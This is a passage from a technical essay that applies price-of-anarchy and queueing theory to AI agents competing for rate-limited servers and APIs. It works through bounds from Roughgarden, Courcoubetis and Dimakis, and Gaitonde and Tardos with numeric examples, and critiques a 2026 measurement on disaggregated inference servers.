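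Delay at a busy server is steeper still. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, the average delay is 1/(u − x), where u is the rate at which the server can finish requests and x is the rate at which they arrive. If R is the total traffic and u is the capacity of the smallest server, Roughgarden's bound is

½ · (1 + √(u / (u − R)))

At 50% utilization, u/(u − R) is 2 and the bound is 1.21. At 99%, the ratio is 100 and the bound is 5.5. For example, suppose 99 requests arrive per second, and agents can send each one either to a server that finishes up to 100 per second or to an endpoint that always takes one second. At equilibrium, all the requests go to the server, where each takes 1/(100 − 99) = 1 second. If nine requests per second went to the other endpoint instead, the remaining 90 would take a tenth of a second each, and the average across all requests would fall to 0.18 seconds.

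The response-time curve in the previous section, C₁/(1 − qC₂), has the same shape, with a capacity of 1/C₂. The server in that example could finish two requests per second, so the bound for tiny users is 1.21 when traffic is one request per second and 2.08 when it is 1.8 per second. The formula requires total traffic to be below the smallest server's capacity, a strict condition for a system with many servers. Roughgarden notes that the price of anarchy also stays finite if agents at equilibrium are guaranteed to leave some fixed amount of capacity unused on every server.

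Operators can therefore also add capacity to limit the delay that selfish agents cause. If an operator doubles the capacity of every server in this model, selfish agents have a total delay no higher than a planner could have achieved with the original servers. In *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing* (2016), Roughgarden presents bounds of this kind as a rigorous justification for building networks with more capacity than they need.

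No single price-of-anarchy bound covers all costs that grow faster than every polynomial. Kannan, Busch and Spirakis (2013) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games* that for a large family of such costs, including 2ˣ, there are games in which the price of anarchy rises without limit as agents join, with the same resources. If some polynomial caps the costs, there is a bound that does not depend on the number of agents.

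The three-agent game that meets the 5/2 bound belongs to the family of games they use. Suppose each agent is replaced by a group of k identical agents, and using a resource costs each agent 2ˣ at load x. If all agents pick their long sets, each agent's cost is 2ᵏ + 2·4ᵏ, and switching alone would add 2ᵏ. If all pick their short sets, each agent's cost is 2·2ᵏ, which is optimal. The ratio of the two costs is 2ᵏ + ½, which is 2.5 with three agents, 32.5 with 15 and 1,024.5 with 30.

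### Three agents and a limit of one

With only three agents, the growth of cost at high loads hardly matters, but a single jump in cost can have the same effect. Suppose each resource in the three-agent game has a cost of 0.01 for an agent using it alone, 1 for each agent when two share it and 2 for each when all three do. The resource could be a tool that answers a single caller in 10 milliseconds but makes overlapping callers wait and retry.

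| Outcome | Cost to each agent | Cost after switching alone |
|---|---|---|
| All use their long sets | 0.01 + 1 + 1 = 2.01 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| All use their short sets | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Both outcomes are equilibria, but the first has 100.5 times the cost of the second, which is the optimum. If a lone user's cost were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 1,000.5. The ratio grows without bound as that cost approaches zero.

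Rosenthal's potential still guarantees a pure equilibrium here, because cost depends only on the current load. The potential is 3.06 in the bad equilibrium and 0.06 in the optimum. The smoothness proof also still works, but its constants are too large to be useful. When a resource has load 1 in both outcomes, the proof requires (λ + μ) × 0.01 to be at least 1, the cost of one more user. Since μ is below 1, λ must be more than 99.

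Unlike the bad equilibrium in the original game, this one does not depend on a tie. Each agent would lose 0.99 by switching, so the stability margin defined by Hill and colleagues is about 0.49. With straight-line costs, that margin would cap the ratio at 1.44. Their reassuring result for games with equilibria far from a tie therefore does not apply to resources with a sharp limit.

The bad equilibrium is also not hard to reach. Suppose each agent starts on a random set, and at each step one agent, picked at random from those who could gain by switching, switches. If all three start on their long sets, they are already in the bad equilibrium. If exactly one starts on its short set, all three could gain by switching, and they reach the bad equilibrium if that one switches first. Any other start leads to the optimum. The chance of ending in the bad equilibrium is therefore 1/8 + (3/8)(1/3)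 = 1/4.

### Capacity limits that no one can exceed

In the three-agent game, agents can exceed the limit at extra cost. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) studies limits that agents cannot exceed. It assumes that each agent adds a negligible amount of traffic and that total capacity is enough for everyone. An outcome is an equilibrium if no agent can lower its cost by moving to a route that still has room.

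The worst case occurs in a network with only a few links. One route has a link whose delay equals the fraction of agents on it, followed by a link whose delay is always 1. A second route has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. A zero-delay link lets agents take both load-dependent links, each of which can carry at most half the agents. A direct link always has a delay of M, a large number.

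In the optimum, half the agents take the first route and half take the second, and everyone has a delay of ½ + 1 = 1.5. But suppose half the agents take the combined route instead. They fill both limited links and have a delay of 1, while the other half have to use the direct link. No one can improve by switching, because every other route is blocked for the agents on the direct link. The average delay is (M + 1)/2, so the ratio to the optimum is (M + 1)/3. If M is 299, the ratio is 100, even though every delay is a straight-line function of load.

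The best equilibrium is much better, and Correa and colleagues proved that it satisfies the same bound as in a network without capacities, which is 4/3 for straight-line costs and 1.63 for quadratic costs. Their proof uses the equilibrium with the lowest potential among all outcomes that respect the limits. If delays stayed fixed at their values in this equilibrium, no permitted rearrangement of the agents would lower their total cost, and the usual proof requires only this condition. The bad equilibrium does not meet the condition, because agents on the combined route could give up one of their two limited links to blocked agents but have no reason to do so.

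A similar argument works for a few full-sized agents with straight-line costs. As in the game without limits, the permitted outcome with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, and its total cost is at most twice that of the best permitted outcome. Both guarantees require that all the demand fits within the limits, because otherwise no outcome is permitted.

### Steering agents to a good equilibrium

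An operator who can choose the equilibrium keeps most of the original guarantee, while one who can only wait for agents to settle into one may have no guarantee. Sometimes a little steering is enough. In the three-agent game, an operator could tell two agents to switch to their short sets at the same time. One agent's cost would fall from 2.01 to 2 and the other's from 2.01 to 1.01, and the third agent would then switch unprompted. The operator could then stop intervening, because any agent that deviated from the optimum on its own would raise its cost from 0.02 to 3.

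Charges can also do this. In the network with two limited links, suppose each limited link carries a charge equivalent to a delay of 0.6. When the agents split evenly between the two ordinary routes, delay plus charges comes to 2.1 on an ordinary route and 2.2 on the combined route, so no agent wants to take both limited links. Correa and colleagues show that, in general, the right charge for a full link is its shadow price, which measures how much the potential would fall if the link had slightly more capacity.

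They also consider a charge that rises without limit as a link fills up. As the operator scales this charge down toward zero, the agents' choices approach the good equilibrium, but their total delay plus charges may stay above that equilibrium's total. Suppose there are two units of traffic, a link with a delay of 1 and room for one unit, and an unlimited link with a delay of 2. The best plan puts one unit on each link, for a total delay of 3. Under the rising charge, agents crowd onto the first link until its delay plus charge reaches 2, so the total is 4, however small the scale of the charge. The extra 1 is a real loss if the charge takes the form of waiting time, but not if it is money that someone else receives.

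For the same reason, refusing a request can be better than letting everyone slow down. Suppose ten agents can each use endpoint A, where the delay per agent is 0.01 with up to nine users and 1 with ten, or endpoint B, where it is always 1.1. An agent on B can always gain by joining A, so the only equilibrium has all ten on A, with a total delay of 10. If A refused the tenth agent, that agent would use B and the total would be 1.19, the optimum. Firmly refusing requests can therefore create a good equilibrium where a limit that agents can exceed may leave the operator none to choose.

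The outcome can also depend on the state of the system when agents start choosing. *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (Altarelli, Braunstein and Dall'Asta, 2014) models users who choose among service units that reject any load above their capacity. In one small example, user 1 fills unit A's capacity of 3 and gains slightly from being there. That shuts out user 2, who would gain most from A. The total value to the three users is 3 in this equilibrium and 5 in the other, where both units have room to spare.

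In larger games, Altarelli and colleagues found that poor equilibria exponentially outnumbered good ones. Agents who repeatedly made their best available move usually reached a good equilibrium anyway, but they could end up in a poor one if they started with the units nearly full. An operator might therefore do better to let agents settle while traffic is light and then add load, rather than restart them all at peak demand. These findings come from a model, so real agents may settle differently.

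### A measurement on inference servers

Georgiou (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Disaggregated Inference*, tried to measure the price of anarchy on real hardware. The system was NVIDIA's Dynamo, which splits the work of a language model between two pools of GPUs. One pool processes prompts, and the other generates the answers. Georgiou describes three linked games:

- The two pools compete for a fixed number of GPUs.
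- GPU workers decide which intermediate results to keep in fast memory.
- Requests compete for workers in the pool that generates answers.

The third is a congestion game if the router ignores stored results. If the router favors workers that already hold part of a request's prompt, the cost depends on the request as well as the load, and the game may no longer have a potential function.

The tests used three machines with eight B200 GPUs each and two models, Nemotron-4-340B and Llama-3.1-70B. Every setup had one worker to process prompts and two or five to generate answers. A test program kept a fixed number of requests in progress, each with a prompt of 128 tokens and an answer of at most 256. Georgiou then calculated an index by dividing the total observed latency by the lowest total that, according to a simple cost model, could be achieved by reassigning the same requests.

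| Setup | Index at moderate load | At 128 requests | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340B model, two answer workers | about 19 | 28 | 284 |
| 70B model, two answer workers | 6 to 8 | 18 | 199 |
| 70B model, five answer workers | about 15 | 57 | 309 |

At moderate load, changing the router's settings had almost no effect on the index. The larger model reached saturation somewhere between 96 and 128 requests in progress. For the slowest 1% of requests, the wait for the first token jumped from about half a second to 16 seconds and later reached 113 seconds. The gaps between later tokens stayed at about 22 milliseconds. The single prompt worker was evidently the bottleneck, so sending requests to different answer workers could not have removed most of the delay.

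The index compares one observed run with an estimate whose constants Georgiou did not fit to the hardware. It is therefore not the routing game's price of anarchy, nor a proved bound, which would cover the worst equilibrium of every game of a given kind. With a single request in progress, the index was 84 for the larger model, even though that request had nothing to compete with. Georgiou treats the low-load values as artifacts and warns that an index of 19 does not mean 19 times worse than optimal. Georgiou also calls the index an upper bound on the true ratio, but a cost model that doesn't match the hardware cannot guarantee that.

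A separate calculation in the paper suggests that routing itself caused little inefficiency. With at least eight requests in progress, even random assignment came within about 10% of the best assignment under the same cost model. This is consistent with theory. If workers are identical, stored results don't matter and delay rises ever more steeply with load, every pure equilibrium spreads the requests as evenly as possible. That is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1, however close the workers are to saturation.

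Georgiou argues that the price of anarchy must grow without limit near capacity because a planner would leave more spare capacity. But a planner who has to serve the same requests on the same set of identical workers can't leave any more. Georgiou also cites *The Price of Anarchy in the Markovian Single Server Queue*, by Gilboa-Freedman, Hassin and Kerner, as proof of this growth. They studied customers who can see a queue and decline to join it, and found that the price of anarchy stays below 2 as long as customers arrive more slowly than the server can serve them. It becomes unbounded only when they arrive faster.

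The highest values of the index are better evidence of too little prompt-processing capacity than of selfish routing. Dividing GPUs between the pools is a planning question. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) approaches it by calculating each pool's capacity from its batch size and processing time. Georgiou analyzed this division mathematically but kept it fixed in each setup, so the experiments cannot show how much a better split would have helped.

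Georgiou also built a controller that monitors the wait for the first token and makes the router choose workers more randomly when that wait rises. In a test where load rose from 32 to 128 requests, the controller cut the index at high load from 66 to 22 for the 70B model with five answer workers, but throughput fell by 13%. For the 340B model, the index fell from 33 to 26 and the wait for the first token among the slowest 1% of requests fell from 28 seconds to 6, but throughput fell by 36%, from 18.2 requests per second to 11.6.

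Much of the improvement for the larger model may have come from lighter load. The controller took about 55 seconds of the 180-second phase to react. If throughput until then matched the ordinary router's, it must have averaged about 9 requests per second afterwards. Nearly all first tokens then arrived within a second, and 256 tokens at 22 milliseconds each take less than six seconds more. At that rate, only about 60 requests would have been in progress at once, not 128. The controller may still be useful to operators who value a quick first token over throughput, but its results don't show how much efficiency the agents or the router had been losing through selfish choices.

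## Waiting for a rate-limited resource to refill

An agent that hits a hard limit can go elsewhere, as in the examples so far. If the limit is a token bucket, the agent can instead wait for a refill. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2020) analyzes agents who face this choice repeatedly. The model was meant for ride-hailing drivers and crowdsourcing workers, but it is close to a rate-limited API and has its own price-of-anarchy bound.

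### Tickets for each resource

In the model, a fixed population of agents repeats activities forever. Each activity takes some time, earns a reward and uses up certain amounts of one or more resources. Every resource arrives at a constant rate, as in a token bucket, but unused resources are not stored. The model treats the agents as a fluid and measures their number as a mass, because there are many of them and each is very small.

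Courcoubetis and Dimakis imagine a booth for each resource that hands out tickets at the rate at which the resource arrives. An agent has to collect all the tickets for an activity before starting it. If each ticket stands for one input token, an agent with a 50,000-token prompt waits 25 times as long as one with a 2,000-token question. An agent that keeps repeating one activity earns, per unit of time,

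reward / (working time + waiting time)

An equilibrium is a set of activity rates and waiting times that meets three conditions:

- Given the waiting times, no agent could earn more per unit of time by choosing differently.
- Agents use no resource faster than it arrives.
- If agents use a resource more slowly than it arrives, nobody waits for it.

Agents now collect rewards instead of incurring costs, so the price of anarchy is the highest possible total reward per unit of time divided by the total at equilibrium.

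### An example with two endpoints

In the paper's first example, agents with a total mass of 2 choose between two routes, which could be two model endpoints, A and B. An answer from A is worth 2, but A can serve a mass of only 1 per minute. An answer from B is worth 1, and B has no limit. Each endpoint takes one minute to answer, not counting any wait.

Suppose a mass n of agents uses A, where n is at least 1. A serves a mass of 1 per minute, so each agent gets an answer every n minutes and spends n − 1 minutes waiting. The agent earns 2/n per minute, which is more than B's 1 as long as n is below 2. All the agents, a mass of 2, therefore use A. For each answer, an agent waits one minute and works one minute, so it earns 1 per minute and the total is 2 per minute. A planner would send half the agents to B, so nobody would wait and the total would be 2 + 1 = 3 per minute. The ratio of the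 planner's total to the agents' total is 1.5.

At equilibrium, half of the agents are waiting at any moment. An agent that moved to B would still earn 1 per minute, but the agents left in the queue would wait less.

In a standard congestion game, delay is a function of use. Here the flow through A is 1 per minute whether the wait is zero (n = 1), half a minute (n = 1.5) or a full minute (n = 2), so the wait is not a function of the flow served. It depends on how many agents are in the queue, and therefore on how many have chosen B. In this example one could write A's delay as a function of n, but the 4/3 bound still would not apply, because it compares the total delay of agents who each make one trip, and here an agent with a shorter delay completes more trips.

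The loss also depends on the size of the fleet:

| Mass of agents | Total at equilibrium | Best total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

An operator who doubles the fleet from 1 to 2 gains nothing, because the added agent time is all spent queueing. Beyond 2, the wait at A is long enough that further agents use B, where each adds its full 1 per minute. Courcoubetis and Dimakis find the same three phases among drivers as their number grows. At first, all drivers find customers. Then they queue for the best-paid trips while customers elsewhere go unserved. They serve those other customers only once the queue is long enough.

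### Why the loss is at most a factor of two

Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove that the price of anarchy is exactly 2 if all agents are of one type, meaning that they have the same activities, working times, resource needs and rewards. The proof uses a potential, as Rosenthal's did for ordinary congestion games. If d is the total mass of agents, the equilibrium maximizes

d · log(total reward) − working mass

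within the resource limits, where the working mass counts the agents that are busy, not waiting. In the example, this quantity is 2·log 2 − 1, or about 0.39, when everyone uses A. It is 2·log 3 − 2, or about 0.20, at the planner's optimum. The waiting times are the shadow prices of the resource limits, measured in time.

To get from the potential to the bound, let F(m) be the highest total reward that a planner could obtain with a working mass of m. F rises less and less steeply, because a planner fills the best opportunities first. The potential becomes d·log F(m) − m, which is highest where

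F′(m) = F(m)/d

The right-hand side is the average reward per agent, including those that are waiting. At equilibrium, one more working agent would therefore add only what the average agent already earns. Call the working mass at equilibrium d°. If a planner put the remaining d − d° to work, each of them would add at most that average, because F only gets flatter. Dividing by the equilibrium total F(d°) gives

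best total / equilibrium total ≤ 1 + (d − d°)/d

The fraction on the right is the share of agents that are waiting. In the example it is one half, and the bound of 1.5 is exact. The ratio stays below 2 because some agents are always working, but it can get arbitrarily close. Suppose A serves only 0.01 per minute, each of its answers is worth 100, and the total mass is 1. At equilibrium all agents queue at A and earn a total of 1, with 99% of them waiting. A planner would earn 1 from A and 0.99 from B, for a ratio of 1.99.

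This form of the bound is practical because an operator can use logs to measure the share of time agents spend waiting. If identical agents in a steady state spend 20% of their time waiting for an allowance, central planning could raise their total reward by at most 20%.

Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025), in *On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy*, show that the bound of 2 also holds when working times grow with use, as they do on a busy server. The result requires that an activity's duration never falls when agents carry it out more often. Steering can't help here as it did for the networks in the previous section, because the total reward is the same in every equilibrium.

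All of the loss comes from work that agents could have done instead of waiting. In *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Courcoubetis and Dimakis show that selfish choices are optimal if activities take no time apart from waiting. For example, suppose endpoints A and B each allow one call per minute, calls are almost instant, and an answer is worth 2 from A and 1 from B. Agents then queue at A and B in a ratio of two to one. Nearly all of them are waiting at any moment, but they use both allowances in full, and a planner could do no better.

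### Rationing by waiting

The bound disappears when some agents' work is worth more than others'. Courcoubetis and Dimakis show this with two types of agent that need the same resource. Suppose ten urgent agents and 1,000 routine agents share an endpoint that serves ten calls per minute. Each call takes one minute, not counting the wait. An urgent call is worth 100 and a routine call is worth 1, and neither type has anything else to do.

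A planner would give all ten calls to the urgent agents, for a total of 1,000 per minute. At equilibrium all 1,010 agents queue, and each gets one call every 101 minutes. The urgent agents complete about 0.1 calls per minute between them, worth 9.9, and the routine agents complete 9.9 calls, also worth 9.9. The total is 19.8, so the ratio is 50.5. In general, if a routine call is worth ε times as much as an urgent one and there are ε urgent agents for every routine agent, the ratio is

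1/2 + 1/(2ε)

which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

This happens because a queue rations calls by time. Every agent waits 100 minutes for a call, whatever the call is worth, so the calls go to the two types in proportion to their numbers. If calls became worth 1,000 each to the urgent agents, those agents would still make the same choices and get the same number of calls, because an agent's choices depend only on how its own options compare with one another. Unlike a queue, charging a price for each call could separate the two types.

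How bad this gets depends on how long the routine agents are willing to wait. Suppose they have an unlimited fallback, such as a small model running locally, which takes one minute and is worth less than a call to the shared endpoint. The agents leave the queue once the wait is long enough to make the fallback equally good.

| Value of the routine agents' fallback | Minutes per call, including waiting | Total at equilibrium | Best total | Ratio |
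|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 101 | 19.8 | 1,000 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 |

With a fallback worth 0.5, only ten routine agents remain in the queue, and the urgent agents get half the calls instead of 1%. An operator who can't rank requests by value can still protect urgent work by giving routine agents a fallback that is nearly as good.

### Which AI agents count as one type

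Copies of one agent with the same tools and the same kind of work may well satisfy the one-type condition, even if they are doing different things at a given moment. Courcoubetis and Dimakis also cover agents whose situation changes from one step to the next, provided that all of them face the same choices, odds and rewards. Interchangeable agents that draw urgent and routine tasks from one list can therefore count as one type. If they are free to skip tasks, an agent with a routine task has a reason to drop it when the queue is long and try for an urgent one, which a specialized agent that handles only routine tasks does not have. An agent's changing situation can also include the length of its prompts, which grow during a session because, as *Vesta* (2026) points out, the agent resends its whole context with every request.

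In deployments that mix user requests with automated jobs, a call is unlikely to have the same value when a person is waiting for an answer as when a job runs every few minutes. No general bound applies when these values differ. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11.7 million requests from a platform whose agents did coding, testing, data analysis and office work. Users started 64% of the tasks and automated triggers started the rest. The median request had 52,000 input tokens in user-started tasks and 27,400 in automated ones. The trace does not record what each task was worth, so it can't show how large the loss from queueing would be.

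### Small agents, steady demand and a way out

The model also assumes that no single agent noticeably affects the wait. This is reasonable on a large platform, even when use is uneven. Zheng and colleagues found that the busiest 5% of sessions made 56% of the requests, but there were about 47,000 of these sessions, so each made on average roughly one in 85,000 of all requests. The assumption fails when only a handful of agents share a key. If the first example had two full-sized agents instead of a fluid, both queueing at A would still be an equilibrium, but so would one agent using each endpoint, which is the optimum.

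Demand is rarely steady for long. On weekday nights, requests on the same platform fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. If the number of agents in the first example fell from 2 in the same proportion, nobody would wait and the ratio would drop from 1.5 to 1. When demand changes over hours and waits last minutes, it is reasonable to apply the bound to each part of the day separately. Short bursts are harder to handle this way, and *FineServe* (2026) finds that requests to language models arrive in bursts as well as at changing average rates. The bound suits automated work better, because that work was spread more evenly over the day in the trace by Zheng and colleagues.

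Finally, the theorem requires that an agent can always earn something, however long the waits become. An unlimited alternative with a positive reward meets this requirement. Anthropic's separate limits for different models meet it only partly. An organization that has used up its allowance for Claude Fable 5.2 can still use the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but the Haiku allowance can run out too, and a monthly spending cap blocks every model at once.

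### When there is no queue

Most model APIs refuse requests over the limit instead of queueing them, so agents have to wait and retry on their own, and some don't. Agyemang and colleagues ran simulated agents against a mock API and programmed them to stop at the first error they could not recover from. When ten agents shared a limit of 50 requests per minute, all ten failed. With a proxy that held requests back and retried the refused ones, only one in ten failed. The rule that agents stop partly explains the failure rate without the proxy, but the comparison shows how much the outcome depends on something like a queue. In tests with two local model servers, which queue requests internally, all ten agents finished with or without the proxy.

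Anthropic's batch service does queue work that can wait, holding up to 200,000 requests at a time on the lowest standard tier. An agent can do other work while its batch is waiting, which removes the source of the loss in the one-type model. But this also removes the agent's reason to limit its use, because waiting discourages use only when it takes up the agent's time.

Waiting can also use up the resource itself. The model assumes that agents in a queue consume nothing, but refused requests count toward the limits at OpenAI. Suppose failed attempts take up a share ρ of every allowance. The best plan, scaled down by a factor of 1 − ρ, still fits into what remains, and the proof for one type then gives a bound of

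1 + 1/(1 − ρ)

This is 2 if no attempts fail and 3 if failed attempts use up half of the supply. ρ stays low when agents follow the suggested waiting times and rises when they all retry at the same moment. Agyemang and colleagues give this as the reason to have one proxy handle retries.

The loss can be even larger when agents control how fast a resource becomes available. In an experiment at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, 20 agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file that only one of them could lock at a time. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that they slowed to the throughput of one to three agents and spent most of their time waiting. If nearly all 20 could have worked productively, the loss was a factor of about 7 to 20. The bound of 2 does not rule this out, because it assumes that tickets arrive at a fixed rate. These agents made the lock available less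 often by holding it for too long and sometimes forgetting to release it.

### Impatient agents

Even identical agents with a proper queue can lose far more than half of the possible reward if they care too much about the near future. The bound of 2 applies to agents that maximize their long-run average reward. Li and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is infinite if agents discount exponentially, so that a reward loses a fixed proportion of its value with each hour of delay.

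For example, suppose a reward loses 63% of its value for each hour of delay, and agents can repeat either a one-hour job worth 1 or a six-hour job worth 100. Repeating the short job forever has a discounted value of 0.58, compared with 0.25 for the long one. The agents therefore choose the short job and earn 1 per hour instead of 16.7, even though no agent has to wait for anything.

The size of the possible loss depends on how much value a reward loses over the longest activity, including the wait. If β is the discount rate and τ is the longest duration, the bound is

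1 + (e^(βτ) − 1)/(βτ)

This is 2.05 when βτ is 0.1, 2.72 when βτ is 1, and about 68 in the example, where βτ is 6. An agent that slightly prefers quick results therefore stays close to the bound of 2, while one that strongly prefers them may neglect long tasks even when they are worth much more.

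## Shortages that carry over from one round to the next

The waiting model in the previous section describes a steady state, in which the queues for a resource have stopped growing. Agents that keep receiving work may never reach a steady state. A customer-service agent that receives two questions a minute but can get only one answered is 60 questions behind after an hour, and each minute starts with the questions left over from the one before. This carryover violates the premise that rounds are independent.

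### Where the no-regret argument breaks

Regret compares what an agent earned with what the best single fixed choice in hindsight would have earned. The standard definition calculates what that choice would have earned by changing the agent's choice in one round at a time, keeping earlier rounds as they occurred and ignoring any effect on later rounds.

For example, suppose an endpoint accepts one call and then needs ten seconds before it can accept another. If an agent uses other endpoints for 100 seconds, this one is ready the whole time. The regret calculation therefore credits the choice "always call this endpoint, once a second" with 100 successful calls, although an agent that did this would have had only about ten.

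The smoothness proof has the same gap, because it compares the agents in each round with the best outcome for that round. If the agents have drained a pool, even the best plan for the next round starts with a drained pool. The proof therefore compares the agents, at most, with a planner who takes over for a single round, while the price of anarchy should compare them with one who has managed the pool from the start.

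### A model of growing backlogs

Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, replaced the independent rounds with a queueing system. Their agents are routers sending packets of data, but they could equally be software agents sending requests to model endpoints. Each step has four parts:

1. Agent i receives a new request with probability λᵢ, its arrival rate.
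2. Every agent with unfinished requests sends the oldest one to a server of its choice.
3. Each server picks one of the requests it has received and completes it with probability μⱼ, its service rate.
4. All other requests go back to their agents, which learn only whether their own request succeeded.

These λ and μ are unrelated to the constants in the smoothness argument. An agent's backlog at the next step is its current backlog, plus one if a request arrived, minus one if a server completed a request.

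A cost ratio isn't much use here. If the agents' backlog grows by a tenth of a request per step while a planner's stays bounded, the ratio between the two grows without limit, and its value depends mainly on when one measures it. Gaitonde and Tardos therefore ask whether the expected backlog stays bounded forever, in which case the system is stable, and how much capacity this takes. They express that capacity as an overprovisioning factor, which is the capacity that keeps the system stable with self-interested agents divided by the capacity needed under central scheduling.

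| Agents | Servers | Overprovisioning factor |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | No buffer, oldest request first | 2 |
| No-regret | No buffer, random pick | Grows with the number of agents |
| Patient, at equilibrium | No buffer, oldest request first | about 1.58 |
| Following a common cooperative algorithm | No buffer, oldest request first | 1 |
| No-regret | Room for one request, any priority | 1/(1 − λₘₐₓ) |

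In the last row, λₘₐₓ is the highest arrival rate of any single agent. Stability requires capacity strictly above the factor in each case.

### Why selfish learners need twice the capacity

*Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* gives a two-agent example, from Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in which both agents fall behind although neither has regret. Each agent receives an average of 0.51 requests per step. One server always succeeds, and the other succeeds 49% of the time. If both agents always use the fast server, each completes an average of 0.5 requests per step. Neither has regret, because the slow server would have completed only 0.49. But 1.02 requests arrive per step and the fast server completes only one, so the total backlog keeps growing by 0.02 per step, even though the two servers together could handle 1.49.

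Suppose one agent sends a tenth of its requests to the slow server. While both agents have a backlog, the servers then complete 1.049 requests per step on average, which is enough to keep up with new requests. The agent that moved also gains in the long run. The other agent clears its old requests faster, so when both send to the fast server, the agent that moved more often has the older request and gets priority. The regret calculation leaves out this later benefit, so the move counts as a mistake by that measure.

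Gaitonde and Tardos proved that twice the capacity is always enough if servers take the oldest request first. Their proof follows the oldest requests over many steps. At each step, a server is either working on one of these requests or not. If it is not, an agent that still has one could have sent that request there and had it served first. An agent without regret must have completed about as many requests as it would have by doing this. Adding the two cases together shows that the oldest requests get at least about half of the fastest servers' capacity.

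The factor of 2 can't be improved. Suppose ten agents each have an arrival rate of 0.11, one server always succeeds, and nine others each have a service rate of 0.09. If all ten agents use the fast server, each completes 0.1 requests per step, which is more than the 0.09 a slow server would give it but less than the 0.11 that arrive. The backlog therefore grows even though total capacity is 1.65 times demand. With 100 agents, the same construction has capacity of 1.96 times demand.

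This result depends on servers giving priority to older requests. If servers instead pick at random among the requests they receive, some systems are unstable even when their capacity exceeds what a planner would need by a factor that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of agents. Many agents with little work each can crowd the fast servers, so that an agent with a lot of work can't clear its requests quickly enough. With age priority, that agent's requests would soon be the oldest and would go first. A token bucket doesn't prioritize by age, because it admits whichever request arrives when there is room.

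### Patience and cooperation

In *Virtues of Patience*, each agent chooses a fixed set of probabilities over the servers to minimize the long-run growth of its own backlog. At any equilibrium, every backlog stays bounded if capacity is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times what a planner needs. In the worst case, n agents choose at random among n identical servers. When n is large, about 37% of the servers receive nothing in any step, so the agents use only 63% of the capacity and need about 1/0.63, or 1.58, times as much.

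It's less clear that agents could learn this kind of patience. In *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems*, Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet (2021) found that agents with almost no policy regret can still be unstable at factors close to 2. Policy regret measures how much more an agent would have earned by following another policy from the start, including the effects on later rounds. In their example, the agents follow a fixed timetable in which they collide in pairs for part of each period and each have a server to themselves for the rest. An agent that abandoned the timetable would gain a little in the first part and lose more through collisions in the second, so they all keep to it even though it is too slow. Sentenac and colleagues concede that the example is very specific, but it shows that low policy regret doesn't guarantee stability at these factors.

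Cooperation removes the need for extra capacity. The same paper presents ADEQUA, an algorithm that keeps the system stable whenever a central scheduler could. The agents exchange no messages, but they all know how many agents there are, each has its own rank, and they share a random seed. This lets them explore at the same time without disturbing one another's measurements, and then independently compute almost the same schedule.

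The guarantee holds only in the long run. At step t, ADEQUA explores with probability (N + K)·t^(−1/5), for N agents and K servers. With ten of each, this expression stays above 1 for the first 3.2 million steps, so the agents would only explore until then. An operator who can give every agent the same seed and algorithm can probably also schedule them directly.

### Servers with room for one request

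In the models so far, servers do not keep a request that they fail to complete. Most real servers accept a request and keep working on it while the agent does something else. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives each server a buffer for a single request. An empty server accepts one of the requests sent to it, tries to complete it in every step until it succeeds, and rejects all others in the meantime. An agent counts a request as a success once a server accepts it, regardless of when the server finishes it.

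Even this small buffer can determine whether an agent keeps up with its requests. Without buffers, an agent with an arrival rate of 1/2 can't keep up however many servers with service rates of 1/3 are available, because it can try only one per step. With buffers, two such servers are enough if the agent alternates between them. Each server then has two steps to finish a request, and the probability that it is free when the agent returns is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which is more than 1/2.

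Even central scheduling needs slightly more capacity than total demand in this model. Abel and colleagues show that an agent with two servers, each with a service rate of 1/2, can't sustain an arrival rate above 23/24 under any schedule, because both buffers are sometimes full at once. The factors for buffered servers therefore compare capacity with total demand.

Abel and colleagues proved that a factor of 3 is enough if every arrival rate is below 1/2, and that no factor below 2 always works. Their result no longer depends on age priority, because servers can pick at random among simultaneous requests. In their simulations, the agents did better than the proven bound. With three equal agents and servers with rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, backlogs grew steadily only when demand exceeded about 90% of capacity.

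### The exact factor

In October 2026, Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, settled the question for these servers. Let D be the total arrival rate and K the total service rate. If every agent has low regret over every long enough stretch of steps, with high probability and whatever happened before, the system is stable whenever

D < (1 − λₘₐₓ)·K

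The overprovisioning factor is therefore 1/(1 − λₘₐₓ), and for every value of λₘₐₓ some systems need a factor essentially that large. The result holds under any rule for choosing among simultaneous requests.

The proof follows two quantities over a long stretch of W steps, the total backlog N and the longest single backlog L. Let b be the fraction of steps in which the least busy server is busy. Every other server is busy at least as often, so together the servers complete at least about bKW requests, and N changes by at most

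(D − bK)·W

In the remaining (1 − b)W steps, the least busy server would have accepted a request from anyone. If L is large, the agent with the longest backlog has something to send in every step. Without regret, it must have had at least (1 − b)W requests accepted somewhere. At most about λₘₐₓW new ones arrived, so L changes by at most

(λₘₐₓ − 1 + b)·W

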